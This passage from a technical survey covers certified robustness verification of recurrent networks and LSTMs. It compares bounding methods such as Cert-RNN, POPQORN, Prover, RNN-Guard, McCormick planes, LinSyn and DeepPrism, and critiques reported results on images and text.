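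and lie as close to the curve as that slope permits. On $[-1, 1]$ the slope is 0.76 and the gap is 0.16, compared with 0.68 for DeepZ.

Zhang and colleagues say that these lines minimize the distance between parallel bounds. That is true only when the range lies on one side of zero, where tanh bends in only one direction. On $[-1, 1]$, for example, CROWN's lines are also parallel but closer together, with a gap of 0.11.

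### Gate products, case by case

Cert-RNN replaces POPQORN's gradient search for gates with two sets of formulas for the bounding planes, one for $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ and one for $\sigma(v)z$. Du and colleagues derive the formulas case by case from how each product behaves in different ranges of its inputs.

The cases arise because the shape of the surface depends on the signs of $v$ and $z$. Both products always increase with $z$, since a sigmoid is positive. They increase with $v$ when $z$ is positive and decrease with $v$ when $z$ is negative. On a rectangle $[l_v, u_v] \times [l_z, u_z]$, the smallest value is therefore at $(l_v, l_z)$ if $l_z \ge 0$ and at $(u_v, l_z)$ otherwise. The signs also affect which way the surface bends, and so where a tilted plane can touch it.

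Once the slopes $a$ and $b$ are fixed, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the smallest and largest values of the remainder, which is the product minus $av + bz$. In the example with $\sigma(v)z$, slopes of 0.462 and 0.5 leave a remainder of about 0.231 at the corners $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$ and about $-0.231$ at the other two. These are the extremes over the whole rectangle, so bounds of $\pm 0.232$ are sufficient. As with Prover's planes, any slopes give a valid enclosure if the verifier finds these extremes correctly, but poor slopes make it looser.

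### What a shared slope costs

A zonotope's upper and lower planes must be parallel, a restriction DeepPoly doesn't have. For some products, this restriction doesn't widen the average gap between the planes. In the example, the parallel pair around $\sigma(v)z$ has an average gap of 0.46, the smallest possible for any pair of bounding planes. On the rectangle used earlier to fit Prover's planes to $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, the best parallel pair and the best unrestricted pair both have an average gap of about 0.05.

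The cost appears where a function bends sharply in one part of the range, because parallel lines need the same gap everywhere:

- For tanh on $[0, 4]$, the best parallel lines are 0.54 apart, while the chord and the tangent at the midpoint have an average gap of 0.46.
- For ReLU on $[-1, 3]$, the gap is 0.75 with parallel lines, and the average gap is 0.5 with DeepPoly's. The ratio approaches 2 as the range becomes more lopsided.

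Parallel planes also leave less to tune, because changing the slope of one side of a zonotope changes the other. Prover can tilt a lower plane to suit the margin without changing the upper one. But parallel lines can preserve cancellations that are lost when the two slopes are chosen separately. In the network with two identical units, parallel lines gave $b - a \ge -0.5$ after one step, compared with $-1$ for DeepPoly's lines.

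### Noise symbols accumulate

Each frame adds one noise symbol per entry, and each LSTM unit adds three per time step, one for each product. In the LSTM with 32 hidden units that reads a digit image in 14 slices of 56 pixels, each step adds $56 + 96 = 152$ symbols, so the final state depends on 2,128 symbols. The verifier must store a coefficient for each symbol in each entry of the hidden and cell states, and multiply all these coefficients by the weight matrices at the next step. The work in one forward pass therefore grows with the square of the sequence length, as it does with repeated back-substitution.

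In a ReLU network, only units whose input can have either sign add a symbol, so DeepZ slows down as $\varepsilon$ grows, as Singh and colleagues found. Tanh and gate products add a symbol at every unit whose input varies at all, however small $\varepsilon$ is. If the attacker can change only the last frame, all earlier states are constants and the LSTM above needs only 152 symbols. Verification therefore takes more computation when the attacker can change every frame, and certification is also harder. Zhang and colleagues ran short of graphics memory for their LSTMs and GRUs, so they represented each word by 50 numbers instead of the 300 they used for vanilla RNNs.

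### Tests against POPQORN

Du and colleagues compared Cert-RNN with POPQORN on eight vanilla RNNs and nine LSTMs that classify digits from pen strokes. They also tested one vanilla RNN and one LSTM with 32 hidden units on each of three other tasks: judging the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxic comments and detecting malicious web addresses. Cert-RNN certified larger radii for every network, and the differences were statistically significant. For the network labelled RNN-2-32, Cert-RNN's average certified radius was 1.86 times POPQORN's.

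That network is a vanilla RNN, which has no gates, so the figure does not measure the effect of the new gate planes. Verified accuracy was much higher with Cert-RNN in most cases but not all. A verifier can have a larger average radius and still certify fewer inputs at a particular $\varepsilon$ if its gains are mainly on inputs that both verifiers can certify at that $\varepsilon$.

Du and colleagues also found Cert-RNN much faster than POPQORN in general, especially on large networks. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite when they adapted both verifiers for training. On movie reviews, one pass over the training data for a 32-unit LSTM took 461 seconds with POPQORN and about 4 hours with Cert-RNN. For a 32-unit vanilla RNN, the times were 139 and 245 seconds. These times don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because training repeats the bound calculation for every example and also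 needs its gradients. But they show that having formulas for the planes doesn't guarantee a fast verifier once the zonotope has thousands of symbols.

### Changes to every frame

POPQORN, like Cert-RNN, can certify changes to all frames at once, although Du and colleagues say it cannot. The bound that Ko and colleagues derive for POPQORN contains a separate $\varepsilon$ term for every frame, and their experiment on sliced digits lets every slice change. Du and colleagues also object that POPQORN's text experiments perturb a single word, and this objection is better founded.

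Zhang and colleagues take the mistake further by presenting RNN-Guard as the first certified defence against attacks on several frames. For lack of a baseline, they compare it only with a version of itself that uses plain zonotopes. But POPQORN, Prover and Cert-RNN had already produced certificates for changes to every frame, so what was new in RNN-Guard was its choice of bounds.

### Do extra hidden units make a network less robust?

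Du and colleagues found that, among LSTMs with the same number of layers, those with fewer hidden units had larger certified radii. They suggest that extra units give an attacker more to exploit and make the network generalize worse. But on sliced digits, Ko and colleagues found that certified radii mostly grew with the number of hidden units.

Lin and colleagues later ran RNN-Guard, Prover and their own DeepPrism on such images, and their results agree with those of Ko and colleagues. The table is for LSTMs with one layer and 4 slices. The radii use $p = \infty$, and the last three columns give the share of inputs proved robust at $\varepsilon = 0.012$.

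| Hidden units | POPQORN radius | Attack size | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 0.0218 | 0.289 | 53% | 81% | 88% |
| 128 | 0.0218 | 0.330 | 62% | 86% | 93% |

Attacks needed larger changes to make wider networks fail, so wider networks are probably more robust on sliced digits. The attack sizes matter most here because they do not depend on how loose a verifier's bounds are. RNN-Guard uses Cert-RNN's gate planes and shows the same trend, so the zonotope method itself is unlikely to put wider networks at a disadvantage.

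Du and colleagues' finding that narrower networks are more robust may still hold for their pen-stroke networks, which have different inputs and training. But the finding is based on certified radii, which can shrink because the bounds are looser as well as because a network is less robust. Until attacks on the same networks show the same pattern, the finding applies at most to those nine LSTMs.

### InterZono: a zonotope and a box

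On $[-1, 1]$, Cert-RNN's tanh lines give a zonotope that allows outputs up to 0.84, although tanh never exceeds 0.76 there. The zonotope for $\sigma(v)z$ in the worked example is also loose, with a lower bound of $-0.19$ for a product that is always at least 0.27. A plain interval gives tighter bounds in both cases, but it loses the cancellations.

RNN-Guard keeps both. Its abstract domain, InterZono, is the intersection of a main zonotope, which tracks how variables depend on each other, and a support zonotope, which after each nonlinear operation is simply a box. The verifier takes the larger of the two lower bounds and the smaller of the two upper bounds:

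$$l = \max(l_{\text{main}}, l_{\text{support}}), \qquad u = \min(u_{\text{main}}, u_{\text{support}}).$$

It then uses this tighter range to draw the lines or planes for the next operation. Weight matrices act on both sets separately.

The benefit grows over time. For example, suppose the unit $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} + x_t)$ starts at 0 and reads frames in $[-1, 1]$. With the zonotope alone, the pre-activation bounds at steps 1, 2 and 3 are $\pm1$, $\pm1.84$ and $\pm2.20$. With InterZono they are $\pm1$, $\pm1.76$ and $\pm1.94$, which are exact for this unit. At step 2, the narrower range also reduces the gap between the tanh lines from 0.50 to 0.47.

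Zhang and colleagues prove that InterZono is at least as tight as a zonotope. The true outputs lie in both sets, so they lie in the intersection, which is no larger than either. The proof covers only a single operation on a given input set. Over several steps, the tighter ranges change the slopes, and the new slopes might occasionally give a worse margin. In the example, the main zonotope's own range after step 2 is slightly wider than before, at $\pm1.22$ instead of $\pm1.20$, and only the box makes the final range narrower.

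The largest gain was on a 32-unit LSTM for movie reviews, where InterZono certified 14.81% of the test set, 2.18 times the zonotope's 6.80%. Both took about 74 seconds for the whole set. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.38% with the zonotope to 17.83% with InterZono. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on the LSTM to its larger number of nonlinear operations.

The comparison may favour InterZono. Four of the eight networks classify Yelp reviews, and their accuracies match, to two decimals, those of networks that RNN-Guard trained. If they are the same networks, training had already adapted their weights to InterZono's bounds.

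Prover's separately fitted planes are still tighter, as the table on network width shows. RNN-Guard's forward pass was also slower on the 32-unit LSTM, taking 5.8 seconds with 4 slices and 10.9 seconds with 7, while Prover's single-plane version took 1.5 and 2.7 seconds. Testing a version of Prover restricted to parallel planes would show how much of the difference in precision comes from the shared slope and how much from Cert-RNN's formulas.

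### Training a network to be certifiable

Certified training rewards weights that keep the verifier's bounds tight, which ordinary training does not. For each training example, RNN-Guard pushes the ball of allowed changes through the network. It then finds the point in the output set with the highest cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the correct class loses probability. Training minimizes a combination of this worst-case loss and the usual loss on the unchanged example.

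Du and colleagues had already trained networks with Cert-RNN's bounds in a similar way. On all three datasets they tried, these networks had larger certified radii than networks trained with plain interval bounds.

Zhang and colleagues compared RNN-Guard with five other training methods. The table shows some of their results for a 32-unit LSTM on movie reviews, where each entry of every word's vector could change by up to 0.03. All figures are shares of the test set, and RNN-Guard's verifier computed the certified shares. The last two columns show the share of reviews the network still classified correctly under attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) follows the gradient in small steps within this limit of 0.03, while the adaptive attack searches through many combinations of attack methods.

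| Training | No attack | Certified | Under PGD | Under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 0.4% | 44.7% | 30.3% |
| On PGD attacks | 76.0% | 0.7% | 62.1% | 46.9% |
| POPQORN, adapted | 74.8% | 1.0% | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| Cert-RNN | 74.6% | 0.7% | 36.2% | 23.2% |
| RNN-Guard | 73.9% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 56.8% |

The low certified shares for POPQORN and Cert-RNN training are weak evidence about the quality of those verifiers' bounds, because Zhang and colleagues trained with them against changes to one frame and then tested against changes to all frames. Both methods can bound changes to all frames, so a fair test would also train with them against such changes.

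Reaching this certified share with RNN-Guard lowers the network's ordinary accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, but the drop was 7.4 points both for the same kind of LSTM on Yelp reviews and for a vanilla RNN on movie reviews. Training is also slow. One pass over the movie reviews took 58 minutes for the LSTM, compared with 9 seconds for standard training.

The last row of the table contains a contradiction. If 65.3% of reviews are provably robust, no attack within the same limits can reduce accuracy below 65.3%, yet the adaptive attack reduced it to 56.8%. The same contradiction appears in all eight RNN-Guard-trained networks that Zhang and colleagues attacked this way. On a 32-unit vanilla RNN for toxic comments, 76.4% of inputs were certified, but the attack reduced accuracy to 36.6%. It also appears in a vanilla RNN trained on PGD attacks, with 49.8% of movie reviews certified and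 29.5% classified correctly under attack.

Either the adaptive attack exceeded the limits, it used other inputs, or the verifier certified reviews that are not robust. One possible source of error is the formula Zhang and colleagues print for the tanh box, which uses the input bounds $l$ and $u$ where it needs $\tanh(l)$ and $\tanh(u)$. If their code did the same, some boxes would exclude real outputs. But LSTMs use the formula for products, which is correct, and they show the same contradiction. Measuring the size of the successful perturbations and running the verifier on the reviews they came from would show which explanation is right. Until then, the certified shares are not reliable as guarantees.

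*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had already trained against changes at many time steps at once, but with words replaced instead of vectors shifted. In one test, an LSTM reads 3 to 10 words and has to say whether the first and last are the same. The attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training with plain interval bounds, the LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, though it needed 300 hidden units and several rounds of ordinary training first. The task is artificial, but the result shows that an LSTM can learn to carry information across many time steps while keeping even interval bounds tight enough for a proof.

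## Text classifiers: embedding balls and word changes

A text classifier looks up each word's vector, called its embedding, in a table. Most verifiers for recurrent networks treat this vector like a slice of an image and prove that the prediction holds for every point in a ball around it. But someone editing a sentence can only swap, add or remove words, and almost no point in the ball corresponds to a word. Other verifiers therefore start from a list of permitted edits, such as synonym swaps, and prove that no combination of them changes the prediction.

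### What a ball contains

Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers, with "movie" at $(1.0, 2.0)$, "film" at $(1.2, 2.9)$ and "boring" at $(1.7, 1.4)$. For $p = \infty$, "film" is 0.9 away from "movie" and "boring" is 0.7 away. A certificate for "movie" at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ covers no other word, so replacing "movie" with "film" could still change the prediction. A ball around "movie" needs a radius of at least 0.9 to include "film", and a ball that large also includes "boring". A good classifier should sometimes change its prediction when "boring" replaces "movie", so a proof at that radius may be impossible even if replacing "movie" with "film" never changes the prediction.

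Real embeddings often have 50 or 300 numbers. For $p = \infty$, another word lies within 0.05 only if every number differs by at most 0.05. With 50 numbers, the Euclidean distance between the two words is then at most $0.05\sqrt{50} \approx 0.35$.

The smallest box around "movie" and "film" is $[1.0, 1.2] \times [2.0, 2.9]$, which leaves out "boring". Suppose back-substitution ends with $x_1 - x_2$ as an upper bound on a rival class's lead over the correct class. Over the ball of radius 0.9, this bound can reach $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$, so the proof fails. Over the box, it reaches at most $1.2 - 2.0 = -0.8$, so the proof succeeds. With a finite list of words, a verifier could skip the box and evaluate the expression at each word, which gives $-1.0$ for "movie" and $-1.7$ for "film".

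A certified radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 and dividing the network's input weights by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged but makes every certified radius ten times larger. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distances between words in the same space.

Du and colleagues describe an attacker who perturbs embeddings as strong and one who substitutes words as limited, which is right only if the embedding ball contains all the permitted substitutes. Otherwise, a guarantee against either attacker does not imply a guarantee against the other.

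### Certificates for embedding balls

Ko and colleagues ran POPQORN on LSTMs that classify English questions by the kind of answer they require. They let one word's embedding change at a time and computed its certified radius with $p = 2$. The three words with the smallest radii in each case included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location.

Du and colleagues found that Cert-RNN's radii, which were larger than POPQORN's on all three text tasks, shrink when every frame can change.

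RNN-Guard lets every word's embedding change at once, by up to $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate. The table gives the shares of the whole test set that were certified, as reported by Zhang and colleagues. The ranges cover networks with 32 and 64 hidden units.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Networks | Standard training | RNN-Guard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 0.03 | Vanilla RNN, LSTM, GRU | 0–0.5% | 63.9–65.3% |
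| Yelp reviews | 0.03 | LSTM, GRU | 0% | 66.4–67.7% |
| Toxic comments | 0.05 | Vanilla RNN | 0–0.3% | 76.4–78.5% |

The results in the last column are doubtful, because adaptive attacks succeeded on more of the film reviews and toxic comments than would be possible if these certificates were valid. Zhang and colleagues report no such results for the Yelp networks because the attack runs timed out.

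On Yelp, using InterZono instead of plain zonotopes raised the certified share from 15.7% to 27.4% for an LSTM with 32 hidden units and from 14.3% to 22.6% for one with 64. For the two GRUs, the share rose by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues tested Prover and DeepPrism on Rotten Tomatoes, again with $p = \infty$. They probably counted proofs among 100 correctly classified reviews, as they did with images. The last column shows results for DeepPrism's tuned mixtures of planes, with each rectangle cut into 16 parts.

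| $\varepsilon$ | Prover, single planes | DeepPrism, single planes | DeepPrism, tuned mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.07 | 48% | 59% | 88% |
| 0.09 | 27% | 28% | 69% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 16% | 54% |
| 0.13 | 10% | 12% | 28% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 2% | 4% |

DeepPrism's single planes certify 7 percentage points more of the reviews than Prover's at radius 0.05 and 11 more at 0.07, but only one more at 0.09, a difference that may be a single review. At 0.09, tuned mixtures raise the certified share from 28% to 69%, but they took 253 seconds per review, compared with 25 for the single planes.

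The table leaves out RNN-Guard because its accuracies on reviews in that paper repeat those in the spoken-digit table. Two of its running times also match those for Speech Commands, so the text column probably contains copying errors.

The results from the two papers are hard to reconcile. Prover certified 77% of reviews at radius 0.05, while RNN-Guard certified under 1% at radius 0.03 for LSTMs with standard training. Looser bounds may explain part of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues also normalized the embeddings and counted misclassified reviews as failures. Running both verifiers on the same network would separate these causes. A count of the words that have another word within the certified distance would also help, but neither paper reports one.

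### Substituting any number of words

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* gives each word its own list of permitted replacements and lets the attacker replace any number of words. A typical review in its main dataset, IMDB film reviews, has about $10^{31}$ possible versions, and one review has $10^{271}$.

Each word's list of allowed replacements starts with up to eight of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space built to keep antonyms apart. A language model then removes replacements that would make the surrounding text much less likely. Nearly half of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary have no neighbours close enough, so the attacker cannot change them. The experiments delete all words outside the vocabulary, since a classifier could otherwise appear robust by relying on words the attacker may not change.

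Giving all interchangeable words the same embedding would be a simpler defence, but near-synonyms form chains, so this would merge 19,122 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The verifier instead draws the smallest box around the embeddings of a word and its replacements, then pushes the boxes through the network with interval arithmetic. For entry $j$ of word $i$, the ends of the box are

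$$l_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} \phi(w)_j,$$

where $S_i$ contains the original word and its permitted replacements, and $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of $w$. For a gate product, the verifier multiplies the ends of the two intervals in all four combinations and keeps the smallest and largest results. If the forget gate lies in $[0.2, 0.6]$ and the old cell state in $[-1, 3]$, the four products are $-0.2$, $0.6$, $-0.6$ and $1.8$, so the new interval is $[-0.6, 1.8]$.

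Intervals this simple can certify almost nothing about a normally trained network, so training minimizes a weighted average of the usual loss and the worst-case loss that the intervals allow, much as in RNN-Guard. For the IMDB classifiers, the weight on the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.8. The boxes also start as single points and, for the LSTM, grow to full size over the first 20 passes through the data. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the LSTM's certified share on the development set from 62.5% to 43.7%.

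The network also learns to transform its embeddings before the verifier computes the boxes, so that a word and its replacements fit into a smaller box. For a convolutional classifier, this step raised the certified share of the development set from at most 52.2% to 72.5%.

The LSTM reads each review in both directions and averages its hidden states. These results are for 1,000 random test reviews, including those the LSTM misclassifies. The attack is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most damaging versions of a review found so far.

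| Training | Certified | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| With randomly substituted copies | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| With interval bounds | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the last network, the true share of robust reviews lies between 63.0% and 64.7%. Loose bounds therefore leave at most 1.7% of the reviews robust but uncertified, even though some reviews have hundreds of words. The certified share for the convolutional network was 74.2%. The paper suggests that LSTMs do worse because looseness can grow along their long computation paths. In the finished LSTM, however, most of the uncertified reviews are misclassified or vulnerable. If looseness did lower the LSTM's certified share, it must have done so during training, by pushing the network towards weights that were easier to bound but less accurate.

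Training with interval bounds takes two to four times as long as standard training, a far smaller increase than with RNN-Guard.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the list of replacements. In the paper's sample attacks, "worst" becomes "toughest", "bad" becomes "wicked" and "guy" becomes "buddy". Such swaps can change the meaning of a text, so a changed prediction is not necessarily wrong. The certificate also does not cover good synonyms that are missing from the list.

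### Adding and deleting words

Insertions and deletions change the length of the sequence, so no ball around the original embeddings contains the edited text. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) introduced ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), which handles such edits. The user specifies which words each kind of edit applies to, what may replace them and how many times the attacker may use it.

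For example, the attacker may delete "to" or "the" once, and may replace "movie" with "film" or "movies" once. The phrase "to the movie" then has nine versions. An LSTM that read each version from the beginning would process 21 words in total.

Many of these versions begin with the same words, so the LSTM can process those words once and reuse the state. For example, "to the movie", "to the film" and "to the movies" all begin with "to the". Reusing the state for every shared beginning reduces the number of words to process from 21 to 12.

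That still leaves too many states in a long text, so ARC also merges states. Deleting "to" leaves "the", and deleting "the" leaves "to". In both cases the attacker has processed two original words and used up the deletion, so ARC encloses the two resulting states in one box. From that box, it runs the LSTM once on "movie" and once on a single box containing "film" and "movies". The whole example then takes seven LSTM steps, each on intervals.

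In general, let the box $H^S_{i,j}$ contain every state that the LSTM can reach after the first $j$ original words have become $i$ words through exactly the edits counted in $S$. ARC computes it from earlier boxes:

$$H^S_{i,j} = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(x_j,\,H^S_{i-1,\,j-1}\big) \;\sqcup\; \bigsqcup_k \mathrm{LSTM}\big(R_k,\,H^{S-k}_{i-t_k,\,j-s_k}\big).$$

The first term covers the case where word $j$ is unchanged. Each other term covers an edit $k$ that ends at word $j$ and replaces $s_k$ words with $t_k$ words. $R_k$ is the box around the permitted replacements, $S-k$ is $S$ with one use of $k$ removed, and $\sqcup$ denotes the smallest box containing both sets. For a deletion, $t_k = 0$, so the LSTM reads no words and the earlier state carries over.

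At the end of the text, ARC joins the boxes for all permitted combinations of edits and bounds the worst-case loss over the result. The number of LSTM steps grows only linearly with the length of the text. It also depends on the number of kinds of edit and how many times the attacker may use each, so the method suits small edit limits.

Merging reduces precision. If a hidden unit lies in $[1, 2]$ for one version of the text and in $[10, 12]$ for another, the joined interval is $[1, 12]$, most of which neither version can reach. As with word substitution, the authors train LSTMs to keep these bounds tight. They report that the resulting networks withstand combinations of edits better than networks from earlier training methods, and that ARC can certify a high share of inputs. The method also extends to bidirectional and tree-structured LSTMs.

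### Certified radii as a measure of word importance

Ko and colleagues suggest that POPQORN could help show how important different words are, because the words with the smallest radii seemed sensible to them. Du and colleagues interpret Cert-RNN's radii the same way.

The printed examples are weak support, because three words picked at random from a nine-word question would include any particular word a third of the time. Certified radii can also shrink towards the start of a sequence even if the network depends equally on every frame. English questions often begin with "who", "where" or "how many", which are strong clues to the expected answer, so a small radius for one of these words could come from its importance, its position or both. Comparing each radius with the average at the same position, over many questions of the same length, would remove some of the effect of position.

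Even exact radii would not measure a word's importance. For example, a classifier could represent each word by one number, add the numbers, and predict "negative" if the total is below zero. If "a" and "film" are 0 and "terrible" is $-3$, the total for "a terrible film" is $-3$. Any one number would have to rise by 3 to change the prediction, so all three words have the same radius. Yet deleting "terrible" changes the prediction, while deleting "a" does not even change the total. An LSTM responds differently to each word, so its radii will usually differ. They still measure how easily moving a word's embedding could change the prediction, which can be very different from how much the word contributes to it.

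A word with a larger radius isn't necessarily safer to replace, because the guarantee also depends on how far away the replacement is. A word with a radius of 0.2 is safe to swap for a synonym 0.15 away, but a word with a radius of 0.3 has no such guarantee if its nearest synonym is 0.9 away.

Running the classifier directly on edited text is a simpler and more reliable way to rank words than using a verifier. If each word in a ten-word question has eight possible replacements, 80 runs show exactly which single swaps change the prediction, and ten more show the effect of deleting each word.

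## 2020 to 2025: choosing better planes for a product of two variables

A gate product such as $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ contains three nonlinear operations: a sigmoid, a tanh and a multiplication. POPQORN, Cert-RNN and Prover all fit planes to the whole expression at once. A verifier can instead bound the sigmoid and the tanh with lines and use planes only for the multiplication. General-purpose tools do this so they can handle any network built from operations they support. For standard LSTM gates, this loses little precision.

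### The formula for a plain product

Let $x$ lie in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so their product can't be either. Expanding $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ gives a lower plane for $xy$, and the other three pairs of end points give one more lower plane and two upper planes:

$$\begin{aligned}
xy &\ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, & xy &\ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y, \\
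xy &\le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, & xy &\le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.
\end{aligned}$$

In optimization these are known as McCormick planes. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used the left-hand pair in the first verifier for transformers, networks that repeatedly multiply computed values to compare the words of a text with each other. The paper proves that no other planes leave less volume between themselves and the surface. The formula gives the planes directly, whereas POPQORN searches for them by gradient descent.

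The two lower planes leave the same volume between themselves and the surface, but the left one is exact where $x = l_x$ or $y = l_y$, and the right one where $x = u_x$ or $y = u_y$. Shi and colleagues used the left one. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* describes a verifier that uses a weighted average of the two planes and tunes the weight by gradient descent to improve the final bound.

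Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, start from the larger of the two lower planes at each point. This is a tighter bound, but it has a crease and so is not linear. A ReLU can express it, for instance as

$$\max(L_1, L_2) = L_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(L_2 - L_1).$$

The usual lower line for ReLU, with slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, turns this into $L_1 + \alpha(L_2 - L_1)$, which is the same weighted average. One version of their method sets $\alpha$ by a rule based on the ReLU's input range, and another tunes it. On the rectangle alone, that range is symmetric around zero, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between the planes unless the verifier has constraints that rule out some combinations of $x$ and $y$. On most of 1,400 verification tasks across ten transformers, the tuned version in particular was more precise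 than the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues.

To use such planes in a recurrent network, a tool has to carry the bounds back through every operation in the right order. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this in the tool auto_LiRPA. Each operation has its own rule for passing coefficients back to its inputs. If several operations use the same value, the tool adds their coefficients for that value before going further back. This is necessary in an LSTM because each cell state feeds both the current hidden state and the next cell state.

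### Both approaches on one rectangle

The rectangle used earlier to fit Prover's planes, with $o$ in $[0.4, 1.6]$ and $c$ in $[0.23, 0.77]$, allows a direct comparison. Both functions bend downwards there, so the chord is the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint is the upper line:

$$0.194o + 0.521 \le \sigma(o) \le 0.197o + 0.534, \qquad 0.779c + 0.047 \le \tanh(c) \le 0.786c + 0.069.$$

The sigmoid ranges over $[0.599, 0.832]$ and the tanh over $[0.226, 0.647]$. The left-hand McCormick planes are therefore

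$$0.226\,\sigma(o) + 0.599\tanh(c) - 0.135 \;\le\; \sigma(o)\tanh(c) \;\le\; 0.647\,\sigma(o) + 0.599\tanh(c) - 0.387.$$

Substituting the lines gives planes in $o$ and $c$. The table compares these planes with those that enclose the whole expression in the least volume, and with plain intervals.

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lines, then McCormick planes | $0.044o + 0.467c + 0.010$ | $0.127o + 0.471c$ | 0.075 |
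| Planes for the whole expression | $0.044o + 0.467c + 0.010$ | $0.091o + 0.552c - 0.027$ | 0.052 |
| Intervals | 0.135 | 0.538 | 0.403 |

The lower planes are identical. The chords are exact at the ends of their ranges and the McCormick plane is exact at three corners, so the combined plane touches the surface at those corners, and no lower plane can be closer to the surface on average. The other lower McCormick plane gives $0.126o + 0.649c - 0.162$, close to the second candidate plane in the worked LSTM cell of Ryou and colleagues. On this rectangle, tuning one weight between two McCormick planes therefore covers almost the same lower planes as Prover's mixture of five.

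The upper plane accounts for all of the extra gap. The tangents are exact only at $o = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, while the McCormick plane is exact only where the sigmoid is smallest or the tanh is largest. These errors are never all zero at the same point, so the combined plane stays at least 0.009 above the surface. If the verifier checked the combined plane against the whole expression, as Prover does with its own planes, it could lower the plane by that amount and reduce the average gap to 0.065.

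The loss is smaller for the forget-gate product $\sigma(v)z$, which needs lines only for the sigmoid. With $v$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $z$ in $[1, 3]$, bounding the operations separately gives an average gap of 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the best planes.

### LinSyn finds and checks the planes automatically

Prover's equations for the worst violation apply only to particular products, so someone has to derive new ones for each new gate function. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) is a tool that needs only the function's definition. Like Prover, it fits a plane to sampled points by linear programming. It then uses a numerical optimizer to estimate the worst violation and shifts the plane by that estimate plus a small margin.

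The optimizer can miss the true worst point, so the solver dReal checks the result. It divides the rectangle into smaller boxes and bounds the violation on each with interval arithmetic. If dReal cannot prove the plane valid, LinSyn shifts it by another millionth and tries again. The process typically takes under a hundredth of a second for a pair of planes.

Paulsen and Wang tested LinSyn on LSTMs with 64 hidden units that classify film reviews. They let only the first word's embedding change, by up to 0.04 in each entry. They used 100 random reviews, and the percentages are shares of those classified correctly.

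| Gate functions | auto_LiRPA | LinSyn | POPQORN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid and tanh | 93% in 37 s | 91% in 1,074 s | 93% in 1,517 s |
| Log-log function in place of sigmoid | 16% in 1,072 s | 82% in 2,859 s | not tested |

A second comparison in the same paper reports 90% for LinSyn on the standard network instead of 91%. With either figure, bounding the operations separately did at least as well as fitting planes to the whole expression, and it was about 30 times faster than LinSyn.

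Paulsen and Wang explain that there is little to gain on standard gates because the two factors have separate inputs. Bounding the factors separately loses more precision when both depend on the same variable, as in the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$. For $x$ in $[-1.5, 5.5]$, auto_LiRPA's lower line is $-0.15x - 0.495$, which is 0.495 below the function at $x = 0$. But the rectangle above shows that separate bounding can lose some precision even when the inputs are separate. A test in which all three tools certify at least 90% is too easy to show how much this loss matters.

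The large difference in the second row has another cause. The log-log function nests one exponential inside another, and auto_LiRPA bounds each piece separately. Much of the precision may therefore be lost in bounding the gate function, before any multiplication. Combining good lines for the log-log function with McCormick planes might recover most of that precision, but Paulsen and Wang did not try this.

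### DeepPrism penalizes steep planes

Lin and colleagues also fit planes to the whole expression, but their verifier, DeepPrism, uses a different measure of which planes are best. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at its centre. Write $z^U_c$ and $z^L_c$ for the heights of the upper and lower planes at the centre, and $z^U_i$ and $z^L_i$ for their heights at corner $i$. DeepPrism minimizes

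$$\alpha H + (1-\alpha)S, \qquad H = z^U_c - z^L_c, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{4}|z^U_i - z^U_c| + \sum_{i=1}^{4}|z^L_i - z^L_c|,$$

with $\alpha = 0.674$. The true surface area involves square roots, which a linear program cannot handle, so $S$ takes its place. For a plane with slopes $A$ and $B$ on a rectangle with sides $P$ and $Z$, its part of $S$ equals $2\max(|A|P, |B|Z)$, so $S$ penalizes steep planes.

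Lin and colleagues find both planes in one linear program and argue that this accounts for the relationship between them. However, no term or constraint involves both planes, so solving for each plane separately with the same objective would give the same result. The height term is not new, since Prover also minimizes volume, although it estimates the volume from random samples.

The area term can determine which of the equally tight planes is used. In Prover, the average of the 100 sampled points usually lies slightly off centre, and this offset determines the plane more or less by chance.

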